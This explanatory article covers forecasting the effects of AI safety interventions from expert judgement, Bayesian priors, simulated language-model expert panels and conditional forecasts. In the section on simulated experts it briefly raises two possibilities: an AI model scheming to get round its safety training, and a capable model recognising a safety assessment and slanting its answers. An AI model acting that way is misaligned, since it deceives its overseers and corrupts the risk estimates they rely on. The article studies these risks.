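# Forecasting the Effects of AI Safety Interventions from Expert Judgement and Few Cases

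## What is being forecast, and why there are few cases to learn from

Forecasting the effect of an AI safety intervention means estimating in advance how much a deliberate change will reduce harm from artificial intelligence, and how uncertain that estimate is. The change may be a filter on a chatbot, a new training method, or a law that obliges developers to report accidents. Developers, regulators and funders want such forecasts because they usually have to choose before anyone has tried the intervention often enough to know its effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

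One way to forecast with so little evidence is to ask experts for probabilities first, then use the results of the first few cases to revise those probabilities by a fixed rule. Many of the tools come from medicine, ecology and development economics, where people also have to make decisions based on small numbers of trials.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 proposed measures for reducing AI risk from 13 frameworks, ranging from whistleblower protection and content filters to staged model releases and public incident reporting. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. This definition is sensible for a catalogue but awkward for forecasting, because a measure that failed to reduce the risk would not count as a mitigation. We can avoid this problem by defining a safety intervention by its intent,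 as a deliberate change meant to reduce harm from AI, and then forecasting whether it does.

### The effect of an intervention

The effect of an intervention is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, all else being the same. Only one of those two outcomes happens. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard in October and harmful incidents have halved by March. The fall equals the effect only if incidents would otherwise have stayed level. Without the safeguard, they might have fallen anyway because a better model replaced the old one, or they might have doubled along with the number of users, in which case the effect was larger than the fall.

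A randomised trial deals with this by randomly assigning people or organisations to receive the intervention or not, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. A developer can run such a trial on many product changes, but it is much harder to run one on a law that binds every firm from the same day. Most published figures on AI safeguards are simple before-and-after comparisons.

### Test behaviour, incidents in use and final harm

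The outcome also has to be countable, and some candidates are causally closer to the intervention than others. The closest is the system's behaviour in a test, meaning how it responds to prepared prompts. Incidents in use come next, such as harmful replies to real users or successful misuse by criminals. Final harm (deaths, injuries, money lost) is the furthest away. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of causal steps from hazard to harm, and treats a model's score on a capability test only as an input to a risk estimate. In a cyberattack, for instance, the damage also depends on who attacks and how well the target defends itself, which no test of the model alone can measure.

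In October 2025, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an automated grader scored the new model as 92% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines on a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous model. OpenAI also estimates that the rate of non-compliant replies in challenging mental health conversations fell by 65% in real traffic, but the report gives no figure for deaths or injuries.

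The 65% reduction in traffic is easy to confuse with the test result, because the pass rate in the test rose by 65 percentage points, from 27% to 92%. The failure rate in the test therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, so the effect was smaller in traffic than in the test. Clinicians who rated replies to challenging conversations found an improvement of only 39%, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. The size of the effect depends on the measure and the baseline.

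Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). A test built from known failures almost guarantees that the old model will score low. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article on AI in deployment, cautions more generally against treating results from simulated or adversarial settings as direct estimates of what happens in use. Tests can also miss a harm altogether. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

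The step from replies to final harm is longer. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts that at more than 1.35 million people, assuming 900 million users, and reports that bereaved families are suing AI companies over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots. No one knows how many deaths better replies would have prevented, because a chatbot's reply is one influence among others, including illness, circumstances and other sources of help or danger.

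As a rough calculation, suppose bad replies cause a share *s* of the harm among users, and the safeguard reduces bad replies by a proportion *r*. If the harm they cause falls in proportion to their number, total harm falls by *s* × *r*. With *r* at 65%, total harm falls by 6.5% if *s* is 10%, and by 1.3% if *s* is 2%. Both values of *s* are invented, because nobody has published a measured one. The formula probably overstates the reduction, since the remaining bad replies may be concentrated in the conversations where they do the most harm.

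A fall of 1.3% would still be worth having if the safeguard is cheap and has hundreds of millions of users, but it would be nearly impossible to detect. If 1,000 people a year suffer the harm, independently of one another, the totals for two successive years typically differ by about 45 by chance, and the safeguard would have removed only 13. So a forecaster may be close to certain that such an update improves the test score, fairly confident that it reduces bad replies in use, and unwilling to bet on any visible change in deaths. A forecaster who says only that the safeguard "will work" could mean any of these outcomes.

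### Why comparable cases are scarce

A comparable case is an earlier use of the same or a similar intervention whose result bears on the forecast. Such cases are scarce, even with 831 measures on offer, because few organisations build the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing severe risks in 2025, so a safeguard that all of them adopted would yield 12 cases. Laws yield fewer, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how recent requirements, such as California's transparency law for frontier AI, would affect actual risks.

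The few existing cases are hard to compare because the models change between them. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants of different ages. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced a user's delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats, whereas today's chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. A safeguard that had a large effect on older models may have little left to correct in newer ones. Interventions also change. OpenAI has since added safety summaries, which carry relevant context forward so that the model can recognise harmful intent across conversations. The company also warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones because its definitions change.

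Developers also tend to introduce several interventions at once. Along with the new model in October 2025, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break. Layering defences makes sense because one may work where another fails, but the estimated improvement in traffic then reflects their combined effect. Another developer who wants to copy only the reminders learns little from that estimate.

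A later bundle of protections shows how a case can become doubtful even after someone has measured it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stronger protections and optional alerts to parents. Researchers for Common Sense Media, a watchdog organisation, posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. According to *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (L.A. Times, 2026), the refusal of sexual role play worked, but other protections failed or got worse, and conversations about self-harm that lasted up to an hour set off only a handful of alerts. OpenAI objects that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the comparison lacks a proper "after" measurement, at least for the alerts.

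Rare harms are also hard to measure, because false alarms can make up a large share of the cases detected. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches all of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others produces about two false alarms for every three true cases. A small adjustment to the detector could then look like a change in the harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the disasters their field tries to model have not occurred, so nobody can check the models against them. They also expect data on attacks made without AI, which are needed for comparison, to become harder to find as attackers use AI routinely.

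Finally, the organisations that hold the results choose which ones to publish. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that developers highlight their successes and pass over their failures. Some results may not exist at all. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically check whether their documented controls match real-world outcomes. Similarly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and found that at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring in operation and to governance decisions.

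### Prior, likelihood and posterior

With so few cases, much of the forecast has to come from judgement. An expert prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, which researchers build from experts' judgements before seeing the new data. The experts may be specialists in the field or superforecasters, generalists whom researchers have selected for a record of accurate forecasts. The structured procedure for questioning them is called elicitation. Researchers then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a result should move the prior. The rule combines the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis, to give the revised distribution, called the posterior.

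Suppose experts think an intervention 60% likely to work. A trial succeeds 80% of the time if the intervention works, and 30% of the time if it does not, because other things can also make an outcome improve. Now picture 100 interventions of this kind. Sixty of them work, and 48 of those succeed in their trial. Of the 40 that do not work, 12 succeed anyway. That makes 60 successes, of which 48 are genuine:

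P(works | success) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%

The other 40 trials fail, and 12 of them involve interventions that do work:

P(works | failure) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%

One success thus raises the forecast from 60% to 80%, and one failure lowers it from 60% to 30%. The failure changes the forecast more because a working intervention seldom fails, while a useless one succeeds fairly often.

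The problems described on the previous pages affect the forecast through the likelihood. If a developer changes five things at once, a useless safeguard may well coincide with an improvement 60% of the time instead of 30%, and a success then raises the forecast from 60% to only 67%. Selective publication can distort the forecast more. If ten developers each try a useless safeguard, three will succeed on average at the 30% rate. If they publish only those three successes, a reader who takes them for the whole record and treats them as independent will move from 60% to about 97%.

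### A safeguard that several developers adopt

The later steps use a hypothetical example in which several developers adopt the same safeguard, one after another. Each adoption is a case, and it counts as a success if a defined harmful outcome falls by at least half within six months. The unknown is the long-run share of successes, meaning the proportion of adoptions that would succeed if they continued indefinitely under similar conditions. Unlike the earlier question of whether an intervention works, which had two possible answers, this share can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to spread its probability over that whole range.

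The natural outcome to forecast is the rate of incidents in use, such as confirmed harmful replies per million conversations. A rate is better than a raw count because usage grows, but the count behind it must not be too small. Suppose a developer with steady usage expects four incidents in six months and adds a safeguard that does nothing. If incidents occur independently, there will still be two or fewer about 24% of the time, and the safeguard will wrongly be counted as a success. With forty expected incidents, the count would fall by half or more by chance less than once in a thousand times.

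The rule is crude in other ways. A fall of 49% counts as a failure, and a fall of 90% counts the same as one of 50%. A success also does not prove that the safeguard caused the fall, because the outcome might have halved without it. But outsiders can verify the result, and developers cannot redefine it afterwards, provided they fix the harmful outcome, the starting rate and the six-month window before the first adoption.

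## Turning expert judgement into a prior

No developer has adopted the safeguard in the running example yet, so the prior for its long-run share of successes has to come from expert judgement. Elicitation follows much the same steps in most fields. An organiser chooses experts, asks each one privately for numerical estimates, lets them discuss their answers and asks again. The organiser then turns the second set of answers into a probability distribution.

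### Choosing experts and asking the question

Few people understand both the harm and the AI systems that might cause or prevent it, as the ideal expert would. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Modelling a single kind of attack can also take each expert up to a month of part-time work, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Both papers come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

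Superforecasters might substitute for specialists, but participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were unsure whether generalists could judge technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. SaferAI instead had superforecasters question the specialists about their reasons.

Experts can more easily answer questions about things that people could in principle count. Few people have an intuition for a "long-run share of successes", but a security specialist can imagine 100 developers adopting the safeguard and estimate how many would see the harmful outcome fall by at least half within six months. The organiser should settle the details beforehand, including which harmful outcome counts, what kind of developer to picture and what else that developer may change during the six months. Otherwise, experts may give different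 numbers because they interpreted the question differently.

Each expert then gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. This format is part of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) and is meant to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a 90% interval tend to make it too narrow, so in IDEA they choose the range first and then state how sure of it they are.

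Experts vary in how they use the range. In the nine-expert study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they recognised that they could be wrong. The average rank correlation was 0.38, but individual experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation does not prove that an expert is overconfident, because an outlier may have good reasons to be sure, or the whole panel may be far from the truth.

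### Fitting a distribution

For an unknown share between 0 and 1, a common choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The height of the curve at a share *p* is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a / (a + b). The parameters behave like counts of successes and failures, so their sum, *n*, measures how much evidence the prior is worth.

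Suppose the panel's answers for the safeguard come to a mean of 60% and a 90% interval of about 35% to 83%. The mean fixes the ratio of *a* to *b* at 6 to 4, and the width of the interval fixes their sum. A 90% interval spans about 3.29 standard deviations if the curve is roughly normal, which makes the standard deviation 0.48 / 3.29 = 0.146. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean *m* is m(1 − m) / (n + 1), so

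n + 1 = (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.146² ≈ 11.3

Rounding *n* to 10 gives Beta(6,4), and an exact calculation confirms that its 90% interval runs from about 35% to 83%.

The panel's opinion therefore carries as much weight as ten observed cases, six successes and four failures. The organiser should ask the experts whether they agree with this weight, because ten cases is a lot for a safeguard that nobody has tried. If three real failures would make them abandon their view, their interval is too narrow.

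An expert's stated confidence matters as much as the range. An expert who is 80% confident in a range of 40% to 79% and one who is 90% confident in a range of 35% to 83% have described the same prior, Beta(6,4), even though the first range is narrower.

The best guess needs some care too. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to report the value they think most likely (the mode), not the mean. The two are close for Beta(6,4), which peaks at 62.5%, but they can be far apart for a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks per year. For those, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is

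(minimum + 4 × mode + maximum) / 6

If the fitted minimum is 4 attacks, the maximum is 40 and the expert thinks 10 is most likely, the mean is 14. Using the expert's best guess as the mean would underestimate the expected number of attacks by almost a third.

### When the experts disagree

Suppose the panel consists of an optimist, whose answers fit Beta(8,2) with a mean of 80%, and a pessimist, whose answers fit Beta(4,6) with a mean of 40%. The protocol determines what happens to this disagreement.

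The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts anonymous to one another. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and asks again until the answers settle or the planned rounds are finished. An optimist and a pessimist would probably move towards each other. Anonymity protects them from a domineering colleague, but someone may still move towards the middle just because the other experts' answers are there.

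IDEA is a modified Delphi with an open discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. If the two experts still estimate 80% and 40%, the organiser combines their estimates mathematically.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also begins with private judgements but ends with a single distribution that the group agrees on. The facilitator asks the experts what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to their discussion. Such an observer might give both sides some credit, so an optimist and a pessimist can both accept a wide distribution without changing their minds. The result depends heavily on the facilitator, and the record of who believed what is lost unless the organiser also keeps the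 private judgements.

Under IDEA, the organiser still has to decide what to average. One option is to average the parameters, so that Beta(8,2) and Beta(4,6) combine to give Beta(6,4), with an interval of 35% to 83%.

The other option is to average the distributions themselves. This is equivalent to choosing one of the two experts by the toss of a coin and then drawing a value from that expert's curve. The mean is still 60%, but the 90% interval now runs from about 21% to 94%. It is wider because the variance of such a mixture includes the distance between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty:

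0.018 (average variance within experts) + 0.2² (variance between experts) = 0.058

The variance of Beta(6,4) is only 0.022. A single Beta distribution with the mean and variance of the mixture would be worth about three imagined cases instead of ten. Averaging the parameters therefore makes the panel look about as certain as either expert alone, even though the two experts differ by 40 percentage points.

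SaferAI averages the experts' distributions with equal weights, although other schemes weight experts by their past performance. The average doesn't become narrower when experts agree, so if nine experts all answer Beta(6,4), the result is still Beta(6,4). That is appropriate if all nine have read the same reports, but too cautious if each has separate evidence. The running example keeps Beta(6,4), which assumes that the panel broadly agrees.

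### How a discussion split one panel

Agreement within a panel can be misleading, as a SaferAI pilot study from March 2025 illustrates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware against a large company. They described the model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The experts looked at five of the puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success.

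The researchers told the experts that the chance of success without a language model was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study. In a two-hour online workshop, the experts had seven and a half minutes per puzzle to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts estimated that the chance of success would rise from 25% to 30–35% with the models of that time, and to 40–65% with a model that saturates the benchmark, meaning it can solve even the hardest puzzles.

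The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two separate groups that reached different conclusions. The first group thought that a model capable of solving hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that the puzzles were a poor guide to real malware development, which involves many interconnected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

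The published estimates for the second-hardest puzzle show that the members of each group moved closer together during the discussion, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Three experts in the first group started at 40%, 55% and 60% and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. Two experts in the second started at 32% and 35% and both finished at 33%. An organiser who had convened only one group would have been confident in an answer of either 58% or 33%.

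With five people, this could be due to chance. Still, agreement after a discussion is not independent confirmation, so an organiser who can recruit enough people for two groups should probably keep the groups apart. Discussion can also correct mistakes. One expert first estimated 75% for the easiest puzzle, when everyone else was between 25% and 35%, and then revised it to 30%.

Other weaknesses of the pilot are easier to fix. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, so some participants felt pulled to raise their estimates from one to the next. They also asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. Experts who agreed about AI would still give different estimates if they made different assumptions about any of these.

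### Breaking a forecast into steps

An expert who struggles with one large question may find several smaller ones easier. In the running example, an adoption might succeed only if the developer installs the safeguard properly, keeps it running for six months and prevents users from bypassing it. Experts have less to keep in mind when they answer each smaller question, and their answers show which step is most doubtful.

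But Murray and colleagues also warn that breaking a question into steps can make the forecast worse. A list of steps inevitably leaves out some routes to the outcome that an expert judging the whole question might have allowed for without listing them. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so the combined estimate describes a situation none of them had in mind.

The multiplication can go wrong as well. If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, multiplying them gives 0.8³ = 51%. This is correct if the steps are independent. But suppose half of all developers are careful and complete each step 98% of the time, while the other half are careless and complete each step 62% of the time. The average for every step is still 80%, but the share of adoptions that succeed is

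(0.98³ + 0.62³) / 2 = 59%

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the steps gave too low a result because the same developers tend to succeed at every step. A developer who has completed the first step is probably careful, so the chance of completing the second is 84%, and the chance of completing the third after that is 88%. SaferAI therefore asks experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. This works only if the experts take that condition into account instead of giving the overall average for each step.

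When steps share a cause, assuming they are independent underestimates a safeguard that needs every step to succeed, but overestimates one that needs only a single layer to hold. For example, if two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests will get past both. But if the same cleverly disguised requests fool both filters, as many as 10% could get through.

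When experts disagree, the combined forecast depends on whether the organiser averages their estimates before or after multiplying the steps. If an optimist gives each of the three steps 90% and a pessimist gives each 50%, their products are 73% and 12.5%, which average 43%. If the organiser averages the steps first, each comes to 70% and the product is only 34%. SaferAI avoids averaging the steps first by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert.

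It would be better to model such links explicitly, but the number of possible links grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that their quantities are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method ignores the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed.

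### Probabilities in safety cases

The same arithmetic applies to the structured arguments known as safety cases. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that a reader must be 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If the reader is 95% confident in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70%.

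These figures come from multiplying the seven probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues also tried adding up each component's chance of failure, and the requirement was again 99.3%, since seven chances of 0.7% add up to about 5%. This sum is the largest possible chance that at least one component fails, however the components depend on each other. The requirement is therefore not strict because of the independence assumption, although dependence could relax it. In the extreme case where all seven components would fail together or not at all, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

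Such high confidence is hard to justify when a component is a forecast. One claim in the example is that the developer will take the system offline within a day of learning that the safety case no longer holds. An outsider can check that an emergency procedure exists and that it worked in a test, but would have to guess whether executives would follow it at great cost to the company. Barrett and colleagues suggest that giving several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the others could still support it if one failed. The benefit would depend on how likely the arguments are to fail together.

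### Uplift and the effect of a safeguard

SaferAI's second elicitation, published in December 2025, was more thorough than the pilot. The nine experts made two rounds of estimates over a longer period, with an online workshop in between. They considered criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Murray and colleagues divided the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it causes, and then broke the probability of success down into the steps of the attack. This gave ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert faced up to 50 sets of estimates per round. To save time, the researchers left out any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

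The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but disagreement about probabilities did not. This may partly be because probabilities, unlike damage, are capped at 100%. The resulting distribution of annual damage had such a long upper tail that its mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. A few answers looked careless. One expert's figure for an attack with AI was a third of their figure for an attack without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of capability. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

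Both SaferAI studies estimate uplift, the increase in risk that access to an AI system causes, and assume that the criminals have full access to the system's capabilities. Neither study estimates the effect of a safeguard, which would have to remove that uplift.

To get from one to the other, a forecaster also needs to know how many criminals would still be able to use the AI with the safeguard in place. In the pilot, the malware step succeeded 25% of the time without AI. Suppose it succeeds 50% of the time with a very capable model, and a safeguard stops 40% of the criminals from using that model. The overall rate of success is then

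0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

The safeguard has removed 10 of the 25 percentage points of uplift. Even a perfect safeguard would leave the success rate at 25%, because criminals can write malware without AI. The effect would be smaller if some of the criminals it shuts out switched to another model.

The 40% in this example is invented. Murray and colleagues propose including the chance of access in future models but left it out of the December study, reasoning that determined attackers could still get round the safeguards on leading models. Neither study estimates the chance of access, so a developer forecasting the benefit of a better safeguard would have to elicit it.

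### Language models as simulated experts

The nine specialists covered only one of the nine types of attack in the December study. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts, instructing a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. They also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario to compare the simulated experts with the human panel.

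The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human estimates, their product is 88% lower. At some levels of AI capability, the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

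The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and their distributions of total risk had thinner tails. Narrow ranges can also distort the average. In two of the eight scenarios without human experts, the results implied that the AI systems of the time reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues attributed this partly to the simulated experts giving wide, lopsided ranges for attacks without AI but narrow, symmetrical ones for attacks with AI. The long upper tail raised the average for attacks without AI, and losing it lowered the average for attacks with AI.

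Several tests have found simulated experts to be consistent, but this does not show that they are accurate. Murray and colleagues compared estimates based on two hacking benchmarks and found that they differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. In another test, the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts. A forecaster who used only the simulated experts might not have learned that the two human groups disagreed.

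Barrett and colleagues tested simulated experts against real outcomes. They used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate a panel of 50 experts in 40 roles, and asked the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the frequency of the outcomes better than the human crowd's did, although the crowd had access to later news. They then used the same method to estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to be justified. The estimates were 67% for the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% for the objection that a model might scheme to get round its safety training. These estimates varied little across ten repetitions, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, but runs of one model on the same question tend to agree whether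 or not the answer is right. Success on general news questions also may not carry over to technical questions about AI safety.

More recent evidence is also mixed. A September 2026 review by Jackson and colleagues describes AutoElicit, which uses language models to write priors for statistical models. Its developers tested it on structured problems such as clinical classification, which are much less ambiguous than most questions about AI risk. Another team found that language models can produce informative priors, but that they are biased towards well-documented subjects and that different models give different answers. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown that simulated estimates of AI risk are accurate in absolute terms. Comparing these estimates with those of human experts cannot establish their accuracy, because the experts disagree among themselves.

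The method is also circular because it uses language models to judge the dangers of language models, so any blind spot the two share would go unnoticed. A more capable model might also recognise that it is in a safety assessment and slant its answers. The low estimates in the December study are compatible with such slanting, but equally compatible with ordinary caution about how useful hacking puzzles are to criminals, a view shared by one group of humans in the pilot.

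Jackson and colleagues still see a use for simulated experts despite the circularity, because human experts are scarce and the alternative may be no estimate at all. They recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight. SaferAI did this by asking a cybersecurity expert to look for implausible values, although a reviewer who starts from a finished number may stay too close to it. A better check would be a randomised trial in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it, because the result would not depend on a language model's judgement. However, such a trial can only measure systems that already exist.

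For a safeguard that nobody has tried, a forecaster who is short of experts could include the simulated panel in the mixture, but should count it as one expert instead of five. The five personas come from the same model and are likely to share its mistakes. With four human experts, the panel would then get a fifth of the total weight.

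## Conditional forecasts of AI safety interventions, and when they state effects

The organiser of an expert panel can ask how likely an outcome is if someone adopts an intervention. The answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some event has occurred. The organiser can also ask how much adopting the intervention would change the probability of the outcome, which is its effect. Conditional forecasts may not show this effect, because whatever leads people to adopt an intervention may also influence the outcome.

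Some conditional forecasts obviously do not describe effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, but the trial itself would not cause outbreaks. A forecast conditional on a safety law is easier to mistake for a forecast of the law's effect.

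### A law that halves the risk but appears to raise it

Suppose a parliament is considering an AI safety law, and there is a 50% chance that warning signs, such as a series of near misses, will appear before the vote. The law has an 80% chance of passing if they appear and a 20% chance if they do not. Passing the law halves the risk of a serious incident, from 20% to 10% with warning signs and from 4% to 2% without them.

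Now picture 1,000 countries in this position:

| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 400 countries, 40 incidents | 100 countries, 20 incidents |
| No warning signs | 100 countries, 2 incidents | 400 countries, 16 incidents |
| Total | 500 countries, 42 incidents | 500 countries, 36 incidents |
| Risk | 8.4% | 7.2% |

Imposing the law cuts the risk of an incident from 12% to 6%. If none of the 1,000 countries could pass it, there would be 100 incidents in the countries with warning signs and 20 in the others. If all of them had to pass it, there would be 50 and 10. The conditional forecasts are 8.4% with the law and 7.2% without it, which makes the law appear to raise the risk slightly.

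The conditional forecasts are misleading here because they compare different kinds of country. Of the countries that pass the law, 80% have warning signs, compared with 20% of those that do not. Statisticians distinguish the two quantities by writing "do" when someone imposes the law whatever the circumstances:

P(incident | law) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

P(incident | do(law)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

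A forecast that assumes a parliament chose to pass the law and one that assumes someone imposed it on every country differ only in the weight they give to cases with warning signs. A parliament's choice to pass the law makes warning signs more likely, whereas imposing it on every country is no evidence about them either way.

An insurer who knows only that a country has passed the law should still use the 8.4% figure to set a premium, but a legislator should not use it to decide how to vote.

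The error can also make a useless law look effective. Suppose half of all countries are careful, with a 4% risk, and the rest are careless, with a 20% risk. Careful countries pass the law 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, but the law has no effect on the risk. The conditional forecasts are then 7.2% with the law and 16.8% without it, so the law appears to cut the risk by more than half. A forecaster who doesn't know why countries adopt a law can't tell whether the conditional forecasts overstate or understate its benefit.

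### The dispute over decision markets

Much of the work on this problem concerns decision markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. A conditional market refunds every trade if a stated condition is not met. In *Conditional Markets* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson suggested comparing the market's probability of war if the United States moves its troops with the probability if it does not. A decision market uses such comparisons to guide a choice, and Hanson calls governing this way "futarchy".

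If traders bet on the safety law before anyone knew whether the warning signs would appear, accurate prices would be 8.4 cents with the law and 7.2 cents without it. An adviser who mistook this difference for the law's effect would recommend voting against the law, even though it halves the risk.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this is a general defect. Suppose traders are betting on whether there will be a nuclear war if the American president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price will reflect the danger of American and Russian forces clashing, but also that a president who gives such an order is probably willing to take other risks. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the same point with an example in which whether North Korea's leader was still in power influenced both who won the American presidency and whether the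 country suffered a nuclear attack. The market price therefore linked the winner to the attack even where the link was not causal.

Dynomight considers whether timing could solve the problem. If the decision comes next week and traders bet on an outcome six months later, the outcome cannot have caused the decision. But something earlier can still have caused both, as the warning signs do in the example of the law.

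In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the bias exists but thinks market designers can avoid it. The bias arises when the decision is based on information that appeared after traders set the price. If the traders already know about the warning signs when parliament votes, the prices are 10 and 20 cents, and the difference between them is the effect. He therefore recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision just before it is made. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as an extra option at each possible date.

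This answer works better for a company's board than for AI legislation. People want forecasts of a law months or years before the vote, and incidents, lobbying and confidential briefings continue until then. Hanson also calls the bias rare, but he bases this on a range of hypothetical cases in which a company decides whether to keep its chief executive. That gives little reassurance about safety laws, since legislators often act because something has gone wrong.

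New information before a decision can also make an untested option look better than it is. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A is the better bet, but traders should pay more for B, because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran a version of this as a real market, in which coin B's type was revealed a day before the close, traders priced B far above A. The prices were right by the close, but Dynomight describes a variant in which the bias could last until the end. Hanson agrees that both versions produce biased prices, but replies that both depend on an avoidable sequence in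 which traders set prices, then new information arrives, and then the decision is made.

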